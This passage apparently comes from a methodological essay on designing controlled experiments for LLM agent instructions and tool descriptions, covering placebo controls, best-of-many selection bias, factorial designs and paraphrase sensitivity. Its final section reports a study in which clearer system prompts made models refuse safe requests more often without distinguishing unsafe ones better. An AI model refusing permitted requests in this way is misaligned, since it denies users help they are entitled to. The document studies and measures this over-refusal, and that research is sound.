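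Wei-Jung Huang used a longer placebo. The real instructions covered data cleaning, database queries, statistics and reporting. The placebo explained how to set up office supplies, in the same format and nearly the same number of tokens. Models completed 68.3% of tasks with no instructions, 67.5% with the real ones and 66.9% with the placebo. None of the differences was significant.

The averages do not show changes on individual tasks. Compared with no instructions, the real ones turned 19 failures into successes and 23 successes into failures, out of 504 combinations of task and model. The placebo, which was advice about office supplies, turned 14 failures into successes and 21 successes into failures. Relevant advice therefore changed only slightly more outcomes than the placebo, so it is hard to attribute any one of those changes to the content of the advice. The placebo did not help here,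 while Nabi's sentence apparently did, so an estimate of the placebo effect from one model or task cannot be used for another.

The same study separated the effects of examples and reference notes by testing all four combinations. Success was 67.5% with neither, 68.5% with examples alone, 67.3% with notes alone and 67.5% with both. If the study had compared only the versions with both and with neither, a benefit from examples and an equal harm from notes would have looked like no effect. The other two versions made it possible to check for such a cancellation, but the differences were too small to establish one.

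An interface change, such as the new date parameters in the Yahoo Finance example, is harder to match with a placebo because it changes what the agent can do. Studying wording reliably requires keeping the interface fixed, as SPRING-5 does.

### Picking the winner and borrowing the baseline

Reporting only the best of many versions can make noise look like a sizeable gain. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the typical standard deviation between identical runs was 1.5 points on 500 tasks. If a developer tries 20 equally good prompts on those tasks, the highest score will on average be about 2.8 points above their shared true success rate. On 50 similar tasks, it will be about 9 points above. Testing the highest-scoring prompt on held-out tasks avoids this error.

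The same problem arises when researchers notice an interesting result among many comparisons. In an early test on 18 tasks, Nabi and colleagues found that the success rate was 7.4 points higher when they told the agent about a very tight token limit than when they enforced it silently. In their main experiment, on 136 tasks, stating the limit lowered success by 4.2 points relative to the placebo. The two tests used different tasks, so chance may not be the only reason for the reversal, but the team would have published the wrong advice if it had stopped after the first result.

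A baseline taken from an earlier run, like those in the MCP study by Hasan and colleagues, also includes any chance error from that run. If a team had used the lowest of the 23 LiveMCPBench scores as its baseline and then got an average score with the same text, it would have reported an improvement of 11.5 points.

### A design that could separate the causes

The most important step is to vary information and wording independently. The share-price tool, for example, returns nothing unless the end date is later than the start date. An experiment could use four descriptions of it, all with the same schema.

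| | Original wording | Clearer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Rule about dates missing | A | B |
| Rule about dates included | C | D |

The effect of wording is the average of B − A and D − C, and the effect of information is the average of C − A and D − B. Most published comparisons measure only D − A, which mixes the two. The difference (D − C) − (B − A) measures how much more wording matters when the rule is included. Detecting this difference takes about four times as many tasks as detecting a wording effect of the same size.

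Rewording a text without changing its information takes care. For *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026), researchers listed the essential content of 88 instruction files, rewrote each file in four styles, and checked every new version against the list for missing or added content. They acknowledge that length, order, terminology and formatting could still differ. A team studying tool descriptions could also ask people who see only one version to answer questions about the tool. If readers of both versions can eventually answer the same questions, the versions contain the same facts.

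The longer descriptions also need controls of equal length. The control for C would be the original description plus a harmless sentence about as long as the rule about dates. Nabi and colleagues recommend testing several such sentences, which would show whether their 7.2-point gain came from adding any text or from the particular sentence they added. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) uses a similar control for prompts that help a model repair its own code. Each prompt has a placebo with the same structure but without the useful content, and an effect counts only if it appears again in fresh runs.

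Comparing one clear sentence with one unclear sentence is not enough to isolate the effect of clarity, because small details can also change a model's answer. In one case from *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" switched a model from the right answer to a wrong one. Each of the four descriptions should therefore have several paraphrases, preferably by different writers. Clarity is a plausible cause if all the clearer paraphrases do better than the others, but if only one does, the cause is more likely to be some detail of that sentence.

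Every model would then attempt every task several times with each of the four descriptions, in mixed order so that a slow server or a software update affects all versions equally. The analysis should treat repeated attempts at a task, and all the tasks for a tool, as related, not independent, evidence. Extra runs of the original description would directly measure how much results vary when the description stays the same.

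Researchers would need to choose the tasks before comparing the descriptions. They could use one model to filter out tasks that it always or never solves, then run the experiment on other models. If they revise any description, they should use different tasks for the final measurement. They would also need to test several models, because a gain on one often doesn't appear on another.

The experiment should also include a description that ought to succeed, to confirm that the tasks can detect an improvement. Huang requires the hand-written description of each tool in SPRING-5 to bring the agent to the ideal number of calls. An earlier benchmark of his failed a similar check, and he dropped it from the study. The agent completed only 51 of its 60 tasks with complete documentation that was supposed to be perfect, and an automatic method scored higher. Wei-Jung Huang's experiment had no such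 check, so it cannot show whether expert instructions would have helped on the same tasks.

The full design, with four descriptions, each in five paraphrases, 400 tasks, three attempts and three models, would take 72,000 runs, somewhat more than the 60,000 that Bjarnason and colleagues collected. Assigning one paraphrase at random to each task, instead of testing all five, would reduce this to 14,400. The length-matched controls would add to both totals. A developer needs the full design only to find out why a new description is better. Comparing the old and new descriptions on held-out tasks is enough to find out whether it is.

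### Clearer system prompts and refusals

Gupta and Tanwisuth's *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) describes an experiment with several of these features. It studied how system prompts affect a model's decision to refuse a request. The 72 prompts covered eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Each priority had three levels of clarity, and each level had three wordings. A vague prompt only named the priority, an explicit one said when to apply it, and the clearest also said what to do in uncertain cases. Each of the 13 models tested received the same requests with every prompt.

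A prompt can make a model refuse more unsafe requests in two ways. The model may get better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, or it may simply refuse more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth separated these with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. If H is the share of unsafe requests refused, F is the share of safe requests refused, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then

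d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that the model distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones better, and a lower c means that it refuses more readily. For example, a model that refuses 70% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe ones has a d′ of about 1.8. If a new prompt raises these shares to 80% and 17%, c falls but d′ stays at about 1.8, so the model refuses more often without distinguishing the requests any better.

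This is close to what happened with clearer prompts. The average c fell from 0.506 with vague prompts to 0.435 with explicit ones and 0.363 with the clearest, and 12 of the 13 models refused more readily with the clearest prompts than with the vague ones. The average d′ did not differ significantly (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). At these averages, a model would refuse about 75% of unsafe requests and 4.6% of safe ones with vague prompts, and about 80% and 5.8% with the clearest. A benchmark with only unsafe requests would have shown a five-point gain from clarity.

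The priority given in the prompt also had an effect. On average, models refused most readily when told to put refusal first and least readily when told to put answering first, and all 13 models differed in this direction. The
priority had a much smaller and less consistent effect on d′.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of wording, because the clearer prompts are also longer and contain more rules. One vague prompt reads "Be directly helpful and answer the user's request when possible." The clearest version of the same priority adds that the model should refuse a clearly harmful request, ask a question if important information is missing, and follow the higher-priority instruction when instructions conflict. The clearest versions of several other priorities also add a rule about refusing. Models may have refused more often because of these added rules, and the experiment had no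 length-matched control.

The measurements have weaknesses too. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, classified the responses without seeing the requests, and further automated review settled some of the labels. The final labels matched one human rater's on only 72 of 105 responses, though they matched on 18 of the 21 that the rater called refusals. The three commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, answered only 28 to 30 of the requests used in this analysis, while the ten open models answered 850. The main pattern remained, however, when Gupta and Tanwisuth restricted all 13 models to the same 28 requests.

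The same distinction would be useful in tests of tool descriptions, though a result about refusals may not hold for reasoning or tool use. Describing when to use a tool may help an agent recognise when the tool is suitable, or may just make the agent call it more often. Both effects would improve scores equally on a benchmark in which every task requires the tool. Adding tasks for which the tool is unsuitable would distinguish the two effects.
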